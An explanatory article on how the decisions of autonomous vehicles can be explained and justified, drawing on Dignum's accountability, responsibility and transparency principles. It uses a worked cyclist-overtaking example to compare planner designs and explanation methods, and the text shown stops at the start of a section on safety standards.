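# Explaining and justifying the decisions of autonomous vehicles

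## What is being asked of a self-driving car

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, is a road vehicle in which software controls the steering, braking and acceleration. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers, often with nobody at the wheel. When there is no driver to question, anyone who wants to know why the car braked, swerved or pulled out has to rely on the company behind it and whatever data the car recorded. Explaining such a decision is largely a technical problem, but justifying it is a moral and legal one, because it depends on what the car ought to have done and who had a say in the matter. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum connected the two problems in a set of principles for responsible artificial intelligence (AI), which she published in several versions from 2017 onwards.

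Suppose a robotaxi overtakes a cyclist on a city street, closely enough to frighten her, and she writes to the company to ask why. The company might reply that a van was coming the other way and that the car's sensors had placed her half a metre nearer the kerb than she really was. That would be an explanation, which is an account of why the vehicle did what it did. The company might instead reply that the sensors worked perfectly and the software rated a tight pass above slowing down behind her. That is also an explanation, but she could believe all of it and still object that her safety was worth more than a few seconds of somebody's journey. She now wants a justification, which is an account of why what the vehicle did was right, or at least permissible. For that, the company has to go beyond sensor data and tell her what standard it holds its cars to, and why she should accept that standard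 when she never chose to share the road with them.

A company may be able to justify a car's decision without being able to explain it. It may be able to show that the car left the legally required distance when passing someone, but have no idea why the software chose that path. Nobody can then promise that the car's next pass will also be permissible.

Scholars of government used "accountability" to cover both explanation and justification well before robotaxis existed. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union, Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition the cyclist is a weak forum, because she can ask questions and judge but needs a regulator or a court to impose consequences.

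### Dignum's requirement and how it changed

The earliest version, from June 2017, is in *Responsible Autonomy*, where Dignum (2017) wrote that accountability for a decision must be "derivable from the algorithms and data used by the system" and treated explanation separately, under transparency. She revised the sentence by September in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017), an article for the journal of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications), to ask that decisions themselves be "derivable from, and explained by, the decision-making algorithms used". She kept that wording in February 2018 in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues), which applied it to robots that work among people, and in March 2018 in *The ART of AI Design* (Delft Design for Values, 2018), a post for a research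 group at her university.

The rewriting made the demand stricter, because a company can no longer meet it by showing who is responsible for the software. Somebody must be able to trace how the software led to the particular decision, and the explanation must come from the software, not from a plausible account the press office writes afterwards. The demand is also narrower, because it no longer covers the data. This is a real loss for software that learns from examples, since much of what it does comes from the examples and very little from anything an engineer wrote down.

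*Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2019) compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie. The pie also depends on the apples and the cook, and the behaviour of an AI system likewise depends on the choice of data and on how people deploy and test it. It is therefore sensible to ask that a decision be derivable from the whole decision mechanism, meaning the software, learned parameters, rules and data that turn what the vehicle senses into what it does. A decision is derivable in this sense if an investigator who has the mechanism and the inputs that the car recorded can recover the decision by running the software again, by inferring it, or by changing one input at a time to see which ones made the difference.

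Both 2017 versions also contain a more ambitious clause, which requires the system to represent the moral values and social norms that hold where it operates and to use them in deliberation. A car need not reason about ethics to meet this requirement. *Responsible Autonomy* describes three levels of ethical behaviour in machines: tools merely carry their engineers' values, assistants follow hard-wired ethical rules and can pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, and artificial moral agents can reason and argue about their own conduct. A robotaxi that keeps a fixed distance from cyclists is at about the level of an assistant, and overtaking a bicycle does not seem to require anything higher. The clause does rule out a car whose makers cannot show where cyclists' safety enters into its decisions.

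The next question is whose values these are. In June 2017 Dignum already wanted designers to elicit the values and priorities of stakeholders "in a participatory way". Stakeholders here are those who use, make or regulate the vehicle and anyone it affects, including the cyclist. In the 2019 book, Dignum calls for wider participation, writing in the preface that everyone affected by AI, directly or indirectly, has both the right and the duty to join the discussion of its purpose. The first chapter calls for the commitment of all stakeholders and the inclusion of the whole of society.

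In the book's treatment of her three principles, the full demand also covers the operational interpretation of values, meaning the specific norms and requirements that a value comes to stand for in a particular system and setting. This matters because a company could ask a whole city whether its cars should be safe around bicycles, get unanimous agreement, and then settle the passing distance in a private meeting. Nobody outside the company would have had a say in that distance, which is what frightened the cyclist. Open elicitation, a process that the people affected can join, inspect and challenge, therefore has to include the choice of passing distance.

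The principles alone do not settle how to run such a process. Yorke-Smith (2020), writing from Dignum's former university, reviewed the book favourably but found no details of how people should act on it in practice. He thought a book about principles could hardly be expected to give such details, but he would have liked a set of case studies.

### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

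Dignum groups her demands under three principles, which she abbreviates to ART. Accountability is the system's need to explain and justify its decisions and actions to partners, users and others it interacts with. The cyclist is one of these others. In the September 2017 article, Dignum gives accountability two functions. The first is to guide action, which the system does by forming beliefs and making decisions. The second is to explain a decision by placing it in a broader context and classifying it along moral values.

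Guiding action presumably counts as part of accountability because the values given in the account have to be the ones that influenced the decision. If the company writes to the cyclist that it puts vulnerable road users first, but that priority had no influence on the path the car took, the letter is a rationalisation. The explanatory function has a different difficulty, because classifying a decision by moral values is already a step towards judging it. Dignum's "explanation" therefore includes a good part of what the cyclist would call justification. Keeping the two words distinct prevents a company from answering one of her questions with the answer to the other.

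Responsibility concerns first the people who develop, build, sell and use the system, and the chain that connects each of them to what it does. For a self-driving car that harms a pedestrian, Dignum lists as candidates for blame the builder of the sensors, the builder of the software that chooses the path, the authorities who allowed the car on the road, an owner who personalised its settings, and the car itself, because it acted on its own learning. She seems to have changed her mind about the car. In June 2017 she was willing to call a learning system "not accountable but responsible", because it directly caused the decision even if it could not answer for it. Eight months later Dignum and colleagues held that robots are artefacts and bear neither moral nor legal responsibility, and according to the 2019 book, responsibility can never lie with the AI system. ITU's *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*,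 a short article by Dignum, describes the car as not accountable but representing all the stakeholders behind it, which fits the cyclist's case well. The machine itself is only expected to detect its own errors and unexpected results, and to hand over to a person when it cannot go on.

Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by which a system decides and adapts, and to govern the data it uses or creates. The 2018 robots paper includes openness about the design process, the stakeholders and the assumptions in this. This does not mean that every member of the public must read the code. The same paper compares AI systems with combustion engines, which most drivers do not understand but trust because a government certifies the vehicle. Transparency towards an inspector may be enough for some purposes, though the cyclist would still have to trust the inspector.

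Her two questions also match a distinction that regulators use. In *What goes into an explanation?*, its guidance on decisions based on personal data, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) separates outcome-based explanations, which tell people what happened in a particular case, from process-based ones, which describe how an organisation governs its system from design to deployment. "Why did it pass me like that?" calls for an outcome-based explanation, and "Who decided that this was close enough?" for a process-based one.

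*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) restates Dignum's three definitions alongside three conditions that the computer scientist Michael Winikoff proposed for trusting an autonomous system. The system should be able to explain a decision that harms its user, engineers should verify and validate its key behaviour, and society should provide a framework for recourse. Bovens would have found recourse missing from Dignum's definition of accountability, which requires somebody to answer the cyclist but specifies no consequences if the answer is bad.

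### How the car arrives at a decision

The traditional design of a self-driving car divides the work into four stages. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible futures with a probability for each. In the planning stage, a component called the planner generates candidate paths, throws out those that break a fixed limit, scores the rest on criteria such as collision risk, progress and comfort, and picks one. Control converts the chosen path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second.

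With this design, the cyclist's question can be split into smaller ones that an engineer can investigate. Perception may have misjudged her position, or prediction may have given too little weight to the chance that she would swerve round a parked car. The planner may have had the facts right but set too small a penalty for passing close, or control may have let the car drift off the planned path. Each stage passes a definite output to the next, such as a position, a probability or a score, and the car can log it. These logged outputs don't explain why a stage produced them, and the reasons can be hard to recover because perception has long depended on learned networks and prediction often does too.

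An end-to-end model uses one learned network to map sensor input to a driving path, without separately programmed stages. Engineers train it largely on recordings of driving, so the distance the car leaves when passing a cyclist may not be written down anywhere. The network learned that distance from the drivers in the recordings, some of whom presumably passed cyclists too closely. Dignum complained in 2017 that deep-learning systems could not meaningfully link decisions to inputs. She was writing about deep learning in general, but her complaint applies more strongly to an end-to-end model than to a car with a learned perception stage and a planner whose scores an engineer can print out.

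At the start of 2026, neither design was universal among robotaxi operators. Tesla, which opened its first robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, describes its driving software as an end-to-end network. In December 2025, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described a system that falls between the two designs. Waymo trains a large model end to end, but the model also produces structured information about objects and road layout, and a separate layer checks the proposed path before the car follows it. Outsiders cannot freely inspect either company's software, so these descriptions are weak evidence about how easily anyone could derive a given decision from either system.

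### From a value to an answer

Whatever its design, a planner needs "safety" spelled out in terms it can compute with. Dignum adopts a three-layer hierarchy from the literature on value-sensitive design, an approach that builds human values into technology from the start. The top layer contains values, the things that people hold important. The middle layer contains norms, the rules of conduct that serve a value. The bottom layer contains requirements, the testable conditions that implement a norm. In the cyclist's case, the value is her physical safety, and the norm is that a car should leave a cyclist enough room when it overtakes. The requirement might be a gap of at least 1.5 metres at city speeds, with the car staying behind her if the road is too narrow.

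Each layer exists for the sake of the one above it, and Dignum says that meeting the lower one "counts as" meeting the higher one in a given context. Disagreement starts with the context. A gap of 1.5 metres may count as enough room on a dry street but not in a gale. A cyclist may also feel that a two-tonne car sitting behind her for half a minute is hardly safer than a quick pass. Slides from a talk by Dignum (2019) show the same kind of disagreement over fairness, which one person interprets as equal resources and another as equal opportunity, and the two interpretations lead to different systems. Dignum and colleagues therefore insist that designers who turn a value into a concrete requirement must keep the value traceable, so that somebody who comes across the requirement later can find out which value it was for.

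Suppose the car passed the cyclist with 1.1 metres to spare, when the company's requirement was 1.5. The car recorded the positions reported by its perception system, the planner's candidate paths and their scores, the software version, and the requirement in force that day. An engineer can use this record to explain the decision. The software placed the cyclist half a metre too near the kerb, so it estimated the gap at 1.6 metres, which would have met the requirement. The pass cannot be justified, however, because it broke the company's own requirement, and the company can only admit the fault and repair it.

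Suppose instead that the gap was exactly 1.5 metres, everything worked, and she was still frightened. The explanation is then short and will not satisfy her. To justify the pass, the company has to go back up the hierarchy and say why meeting the requirement counts as following the norm, why following the norm counts as respecting the value, and who agreed to each step. If it never kept the record, it cannot begin to do this. If it has the record but wrote down no requirement, it can tell her what the car did but then has to invent a standard to judge it by. If it chose the 1.5 metres in private, a regulator may accept the number, but the cyclist can fairly ask why no one who rides a bicycle took part in the decision.

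## Deriving a decision from the planner

Suppose a robotaxi is following a cyclist along a road with a solid centre line that it may not legally cross. The planner has to choose between staying behind her, squeezing past inside the lane, and crossing the line to give her plenty of room. The car stays behind, the passenger misses his train, and he asks the company to show how the software reached this decision. Under Dignum's principle, the decision should be derivable from the mechanism by running the software again, by inference, or by changing the inputs, but a car that allows one of these methods may not allow the others.

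### Three senses of "derivable"

An engineer at the company would probably try replay first. She loads the software version the car was running, feeds in the recorded inputs and checks whether it again chooses to stay behind. She needs everything that could have affected the result: the sensor data, the map, the learned parameters, whatever the software had stored from the previous few seconds, and any random numbers it drew. If one of these is missing, the replay may produce a different manoeuvre, or match the original only by chance. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has called for better event recording in autonomous vehicles, as Omeiza, Webb and colleagues noted in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021).

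Timing is easy to leave out of the record. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes an autonomous vehicle as a distributed system, whose sensors and computers hold separate data and need time to reconcile them. One camera may detect a pedestrian who is not yet in another camera's view. The car may not have time to wait for the two to agree, so engineers must decide how much disagreement it can act on. The planner's picture of the road therefore depends partly on which messages have arrived when it runs. If the log holds every camera frame but no arrival times, a replay may use a more complete picture than the car had at the time. Cooper and Levy want regulators to have recordings that let them distinguish errors caused by acting before the data were reconciled from software bugs and faulty hardware.

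Even a perfect replay shows the passenger only that the software would do the same thing again, not why it did it.

The passenger would get a reason from a derivation by inference, in which the decision follows from the beliefs, goals and ranked norms that the mechanism represents, much as a conclusion follows from premises. *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, describes what a program would have to record for this. The program's answer to a question about its past conduct is valid if it follows from the log of the program's reasoning and comes with the reasons it depends on, so that it should no longer follow if the engineer deletes those reasons from the log. The log must also include rejected options and failed plans. Otherwise the company could tell the passenger that the car stayed behind but not why it didn't pass wide.

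A decision can't be derived from the planner if the planner represents nothing that could serve as a premise. The derivation also fails, though this is harder to notice, if the planner stores a list of norms that had no effect on the steering.

The third sense is causal dependence, in which a factor mattered if changing it would have changed the decision. The engineer reruns the software with the centre line erased and looks at what the car does. She needs no stored reasons, only a mechanism she can run and an input she can alter without disturbing the others. The best-known weakness of this test is that it can miss both of two factors when each was enough on its own. Suppose a lorry was also coming the other way. The car would still stay behind if she erased only the line or removed only the lorry, because the other factor would remain. Changing one thing at a time, she would conclude that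 neither mattered, while a derivation by inference would correctly list both. The car pulls out only when she removes them together.

### Where the decision is made

All of this assumes that the car made the decision. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum distinguishes between decisions made by a human, by the infrastructure, by the machine, and by chance.

Human control ranges from an autopilot under human supervision to a "guardian angel" that supervises the human. In the cyclist's case, a remote operator might have to approve crossing the line. Accountability then passes to the operator, and part of the decision derives from her judgment. Nobody can replay her reasoning, so the record has to show what she could see on her screen and how long she had to decide. Dignum accordingly requires the system to give the person enough information when she must step in.

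Infrastructure can prevent the dilemma from arising. Dignum's example is a smart highway that controls the vehicles on it, and a separate cycle track would also work by keeping the cyclist away from the cars. The moral reasoning then takes place beforehand, and an institution is responsible for it. A highway authority did something similar on the road in the example when it painted the solid line, presumably after judging that overtaking there was dangerous. When the company sets the planner's penalty for crossing that line, it in effect decides how far to defer to the authority.

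An artificial moral agent, the most advanced of Dignum's three levels, makes its own decisions and accounts for them by explaining its deliberation. Few planners come near that level, but an ordinary planner also makes its choices inside the car, so an investigator has to look there for how a decision was derived.

The last option is for the car to choose at random, on the theory that when both courses are wrong it is better not to choose deliberately. Dignum holds that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible in that case, which seems too strong. If the car logged the random number it used to decide between waiting and passing wide, an engineer can replay the decision exactly, though she cannot infer it, because no belief or norm favoured the outcome. Somebody at the company also decided to use a lottery and set the odds, and a regulator can ask the company to defend both decisions.

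### Weighted costs

A common kind of planner multiplies each of an option's scores by a weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the lowest total. In the table, higher scores are worse, and the weights are 1 for risk, 0.5 for delay and 3 for crossing the line. The numbers are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Risk | Delay | Line crossing | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
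| Pass close | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Pass wide over the line | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The car stays behind because 4 is the lowest cost. Replay is easy if the company has kept the scores and weights, since anyone can redo the sum. Causal tests are easy too. If the weight on crossing the line falls below 2, the cost of passing wide drops below 4 and the car pulls out. The same happens if the delay score for staying behind rises above 8, say because the cyclist is slower or the road is longer. If faulty sensors place her so near the kerb that the risk score for passing close drops from 8 to 3, the car passes close. An investigator can work out exactly how large a sensor error that would have taken.

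The weights also work as exchange rates. With a weight of 3 on the line and 0.5 on delay, crossing the line once counts as much as six units of delay. A unit of risk counts as much as two units of delay, so other things being equal, the planner will expose the cyclist to one more unit of risk whenever that saves the passenger more than two units of delay. This follows from the weights even if nobody at the company thought of it that way.

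Weights also interact, so changing one can have unintended effects. Suppose the company raises the weight on delay to 1.5 because passengers have complained. Staying behind now has a cost of 10, passing close 8, and passing wide 5, so the car passes wide. Then someone objects to the line crossing, and an engineer raises the weight on it from 3 to 7. This raises the cost of passing wide to 9, which makes passing close the lowest-cost option. A change meant to make the car more law-abiding has made it choose the most dangerous of the three manoeuvres. A derivation would reveal this immediately if someone thought to run it.

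With the original weights, the passenger can get a complete derivation of why he missed his train, but he can still ask why the line weight is 3. At 1.9, the car would have passed wide, at a cost of 3.9 against 4, and the company could have given the cyclist an equally complete derivation of that decision. Engineers may have set the weight by hand or fitted it to recordings of human driving, but either way it is a given in the calculation.

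### Ranked rules

One way to avoid exchange rates between criteria is to rank them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a ranking method they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each rule is a function that gives every possible course of events a number, zero or higher, for how badly it violates the rule. For a speed limit, the number might be the time the car spends above the limit, so that a car with good reason to speed does so only briefly. The rules forbid nothing outright, because sometimes every outcome is terrible and the car still has to pick the least terrible one.

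A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. When the order is complete, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses the second only to break a tie.

If risk is ranked first in the example, the car stays behind, because staying behind has a risk of 1 and passing wide has a risk of 2. The planner never compares delay or considers the centre line. A car that refused even the smallest extra risk would hardly ever overtake, so engineers can soften the rule with a threshold. One of the nuTonomy rules measures only how far the car's clearance from an obstacle falls short of a set distance, so all larger distances count as equally good. If the planner likewise treats risks of 2 or less as tied, it rules out passing close and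 applies the next rule to staying behind and passing wide. The car then stays behind if law ranks above delay, because passing wide crosses the line, and passes wide if delay ranks above law, because staying behind causes 6 units of delay.

Censi and colleagues obtained the same kind of reversal with their own planner in a test where the car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance outranked lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough space. When the ranking was reversed, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule specified, which would have been the close pass if the stationary vehicle had been a cyclist.

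In a harsher test, the planner was made to detect two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could not brake in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path allowed more braking and a slower impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. Both decisions can be derived from the planner, but replaying it cannot settle whether a company may accept a faster crash to avoid being at fault.

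Ranking and weighting overlap. Two papers on rulebooks, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), treat a weighted planner as one in which all the rules have equal rank. In the cyclist's case, equal rank alone would not single out a manoeuvre, because each one beats each of the others on some criterion, so the choice depends on the weights. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so a rulebook can itself contain weights.

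Weights can also imitate a ranking, up to a point. If low risks are still treated as tied, and delay has a weight of 1 and the line a weight of 10, the car behaves as though law came before delay until the delay score passes 10, when it pulls out. Under a true ranking, it would never pull out, however long the delay. That is reassuring to someone who thinks a car should never break traffic law to save time, but hard on a passenger who has been stuck behind a bicycle for twenty kilometres.

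A rulebook may leave some priorities open. If law and delay have no order between them, staying behind and passing wide are incomparable, so neither is better and they are not equally good. Censi and colleagues see this openness as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the few priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to act, so developers add priorities until the order is complete. Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulation should set the priorities concerning safety and liability, after an informed public discussion, and that engineers should not choose them. The remaining choices may count as implementation details. It is not obvious whether the passenger's question concerns a priority for regulators or an implementation detail. It involves both the law on the centre line and customers' expectations about delay, and *Rule-based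 Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists law and customer expectations as legitimate sources of rules.

nuTonomy's cars ran on about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They considered the ranking of the groups open to discussion, except that human safety comes first. With human safety fixed in first place, twelve groups can be ranked in almost 40 million ways. Dignum had already pointed out that changing the order in which a system applies its rules can lead to very different decisions, and that the order depends on values.

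The derivation does not justify the ranking, just as the sum did not justify the weight of 3, so the justification has to come from outside. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, includes an algorithm that starts from a default rulebook and swaps the priorities of rule groups until the result agrees as well as possible with people's stated preferences between sample paths. A company that did this could tell a passenger where its ranking came from, though the passenger might then ask who those people were and whether they included cyclists. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that rulebooks handle priorities while the car is running but need explicit documentation at the design stage. If the designers did not record why they ranked law above delay, the reason will not be in the car's logs.

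### Agents with beliefs and goals

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps a list of beliefs about its surroundings, a set of goals, and the plans it has committed to. A belief is just a stored statement, such as "car ahead in left lane", that other software adds or deletes as the sensor data change. Each plan has a trigger, a guard (a condition that must hold before the plan can run) and some actions. In an example from *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022), the trigger is a potential collision, the guard is that a pedestrian is ahead, and the action is to check for a safe gap.

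In the cyclist example, the plan for passing might have a slow vehicle ahead as its trigger, a broken centre line and an empty oncoming lane as its guard, and passing wide as its action. The line is solid, so the guard fails and the car falls back on a plan for following. The decision is easy to derive by inference because the log contains both the belief about the line and the failed guard, which are enough to answer the passenger in one sentence.

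The main attraction of these agents is that engineers can prove things about them in advance. The computer scientists Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues use model checking, in which a tool examines every way the program could run within a model of its surroundings and reports whether a stated property always holds. Their usual tool is AJPF, an extension of a checker for Java programs (*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, 2017). In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), they used model checking to verify that a driving agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They also programmed an agent with the British rule of keeping to the left-hand lane except when overtaking.

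While a replay covers one past decision, a proof of this kind covers every decision the program could make, including those on roads the vehicle has never driven on, provided that the model is right. This is why *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving an autonomous system's executive decisions to BDI agents or similar components. Its examples include an aircraft-control agent that researchers checked against Britain's Rules of the Air, and a program verified to choose the least bad option when every available option is unethical.

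The proof about acceleration, however, concerns what the agent believes, so it does not establish that the cyclist is safe. If the sensors place her half a metre too close to the kerb, the agent will believe it has room to pass and will frighten her without violating the verified property. An investigator can still use the proof to direct the search for the fault towards perception.

A property can also hold for an uninteresting reason. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) used model checking on the obligations and permissions of a self-driving car, and the tool confirmed that the car was permitted not to make a deliberate point of driving defensively. But every course the model could take from the state being checked was defensive anyway, so the result would have been the same whatever the weights. The output "satisfied" therefore reveals very little about the car's priorities.

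With rigid guards, a car whose only overtaking plan requires a broken line also cannot weigh a small infringement against a long wait, or against a child running into its lane. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* lists a way of handling broken traffic rules as future work. Engineers could add a plan for each exception, but each new plan would encode a judgement about when breaking the law is acceptable.

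### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model contains no table of scores for an engineer to read, but she may still be able to replay the decision. If the company has kept the inputs and the exact parameters, and the network always gives the same output for the same input, she can reproduce the path. Some models generate several candidate paths and sample one, in which case she also needs the random numbers. Rounding differences between processors can occasionally change a close decision.

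These models fail at inference. The network may have millions of learned weights, but none of them is a penalty for crossing the line, as the planner's weight of 3 was. An engineer could score the path afterwards and look for planner weights that would have led to the same choice. With the other two weights at 1 and 0.5, any line weight above 2 fits the decision to stay behind, and so does a ranking that puts law before delay. Any of these might be the reason for the network's choice, and one decision is not enough to determine which. With replay alone, an end-to-end model can therefore satisfy the first half of Dignum's demand, that decisions be derivable from the algorithm, but not the second, that the algorithm explain them.

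Causal tests are more promising, and many explanation methods rely on them. The engineer can edit the centre line out of the recorded video and run the network again. If the car now passes wide, the line mattered. If it stays behind, the result is harder to interpret. Solid lines tend to appear on bends and narrow roads, so the network may have learned to stay back on bends, or the editing may have left traces that affected the output. Even a clear result shows only that the line made a difference. The drivers in the training recordings may have waited out of respect for the law or because they could not see round the corner, and the network would have learned much the same behaviour in either case.

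Some researchers try to restore written rules to learned driving systems. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) combines models that turn camera images and language into driving actions with explicit checks, based on the British Highway Code, for speed, following distance and priority between road users. One formula multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road conditions and the vehicle. An engineer can derive the result of such a check by hand. She can also see that, because only the largest factor counts, fog on an icy road requires no more distance than the worse of the two alone, a judgement someone might dispute. But she can't derive the path itself from the check, since the network may have arrived at a compliant path for reasons unrelated to the rule.

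Outsiders can seldom do any of this without the source code. *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2021) reports that legislators have chosen to examine how the vehicle behaves in tests instead of controlling its software. On the road in the example, the weighted planner, the rulebook that puts law before delay and the BDI agent would all stay behind the cyclist, and an end-to-end model might well do the same, so an inspector at the roadside would see no difference between them. If the delay score rises from 6 to 9, the weighted planner's total is 5.5 for staying behind and 5 for passing wide. It chooses the lower total and crosses the line, while the rulebook and the agent still stay behind. The inspector would discover this difference only by testing the cars on a longer road.

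## Explanations and whether they match the decision

The passenger who missed his train while the robotaxi waited behind a cyclist could get several different explanations from the company. It might send him a camera image with the solid centre line highlighted in red, a list of the factors that counted most, or a statement that the car would have overtaken if the line had been broken. If the car runs a model that writes text as it drives, the company might forward what the model wrote at the time, such as "Staying behind the cyclist because the centre line is solid". The passenger cannot tell whether any of these explanations is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the decision.

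An explanation can match everything a passenger saw and still be unfaithful to how the car made its decision. Suppose a car waits behind a cyclist on a bend with a solid centre line, and tells the passenger that it waited because of the line. If the car's end-to-end model learned to hang back on bends and its decisions don't depend on centre lines, the explanation is false. The passenger would be wrong to conclude from it that the car will wait behind a cyclist on a straight road with a solid line.

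### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, from lowest to highest. Association questions are about which things occur together, such as how often the company's cars wait when the line is solid. Intervention questions are about what would happen if somebody changed something, such as what the cars would do if a road crew painted a solid line here. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular past event would have gone under different conditions. The passenger is asking a counterfactual question, which is whether the car would have overtaken on this trip if the line had been broken. In general, evidence from one level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one.

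Suppose a company looks up 100 of its car's encounters with cyclists on roads with solid lines, 80 of them on bends, and 100 on roads with broken lines, 20 of them on bends. If the car waits behind the cyclist on every bend and never on a straight, it will have waited in 80% of the encounters at solid lines and 20% of those at broken ones, even though the line has no effect on its decision. Painting a solid line on a straight road would reveal this, because the car would still overtake there.

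A counterfactual question is harder still, because everything else about the trip has to stay the same, including the cyclist's speed and the errors in the sensor readings. An engineer with a complete recording and a copy of the software can answer one by editing the recording and rerunning the software. Most popular ways of explaining a driving decision are less direct.

### Heat maps and rankings

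A heat map colours the parts of a camera image that mattered to a network's output. Grad-CAM, a common method, starts from the network's internal feature detectors, which respond to patterns such as edges or wheels. It weights each detector by how strongly the output would react to a small change in that detector, then adds up the weighted responses at each place in the image. The resulting map shows an engineer where to look, but if it highlights a cyclist, she still does not know whether the cyclist made the car slow down or led the software to calculate that there was room to pass.

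Engineers can get more out of a heat map by measuring how much of it falls on things that matter for driving. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in a system that generates difficult scenes for testing driving software. The system breaks the network's internal activity into concepts such as pavement or oncoming cars, then merges the maps of the most important concepts, giving more weight to the more active ones. The mismatch score is the share of the merged map that lies outside the lanes, the other vehicles and anything else relevant. If 70% of the map lies on the road, the line and the cyclist, the score is 0.3. An engineer can treat a high score as a warning that the network may be responding to the sky or to buildings. A low score is less informative, since a network can respond to the right things and still misjudge them.

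SPHINX then passes the maps, along with measures of uncertainty and unsteady steering, to a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and produces text. This model writes a diagnosis of what went wrong. The diagnosis is only a hypothesis, because the model did not drive the car. Do and colleagues use the diagnoses to generate new scenes aimed at the supposed weakness, then retrain the driving software on them. If the software improves, the diagnosis was useful, though not necessarily correct.

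Heat maps also raise more basic doubts. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, cite experiments in which many heat maps stayed the same after researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, so those maps cannot have been showing what the network learned. They also cite a finding that Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving software never used.

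SHAP was the most common method in a review of 84 papers on explaining autonomous driving. It produces a ranked list of factors rather than a picture, using a rule from game theory for dividing a prize among team members. To find a factor's share, it adds the factors one at a time, measures how much the output changes when that factor is added, and averages the change over every possible order.

In the earlier case, either an oncoming lorry or the solid line was enough to keep the car behind the cyclist. The output is 1 if the car waits and 0 if it passes wide. If the line is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the lorry then adds nothing. If the lorry is added first, it contributes 1 and the line adds nothing. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each factor 0.5, whereas erasing one factor at a time would miss both.

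A different car waits only when there is both a solid line and a lorry. Whichever factor is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each again averages 0.5. SHAP therefore gives the two cars identical explanations, even though they behave differently on an empty road with a solid line, where the first waits and the second pulls out.

Software cannot simply run without a factor, so SHAP has to substitute other values for it, usually typical ones from a dataset. The scores depend on which values it substitutes.

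### Counterfactuals and causal models

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the situation that would have changed the decision. If the car used the weighted planner from the earlier example, the company could tell the passenger that the car would have overtaken if the expected delay had been a little over a third longer. This directly answers the question "why didn't it overtake?" and gives him a claim he could check.

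To find such a change, a program searches for the altered input closest to the original that produces a different output. The explanation therefore depends on how somebody has defined "closest". If moving the cyclist by 20 centimetres counts as a smaller change than removing the lorry, the explanation will be about the cyclist rather than the lorry. The program may also find a change that could not happen by itself, such as the cyclist slowing down without the car behind getting any closer.

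A structural causal model represents such connections as a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with an equation that calculates each variable from those that point to it. For the close pass that frightened the cyclist, the arrows might lead from low sun to a wrong estimate of her position, then to an overestimated gap, and then to the path the car took. To predict what an intervention would do, an engineer sets one variable by hand, deletes the arrows that lead into it and recalculates everything downstream. The diagram also shows her that the overestimated gap resulted from an earlier error and that the sun is closer to the original cause.

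Engineers can draw the arrows in a causal diagram from what they know about the software, or use an algorithm that infers them from data. A typical algorithm checks which variables are still associated after accounting for the others. Either way, the arrows may be wrong, and a diagram with a wrong arrow will give a precise but false answer to the passenger's question.

### What the safety standards ask for

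Safety engineers want explanations because they must assemble evidence that a car is acceptably safe. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) asked which explanation methods produce the kind of evidence that four safety publications call for. These are the University of York's AMLAS guidance on assuring machine learning and three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which cover functional safety (ISO 26262), hazards that arise without any fault (ISO 21448) and artificial intelligence in road vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800).

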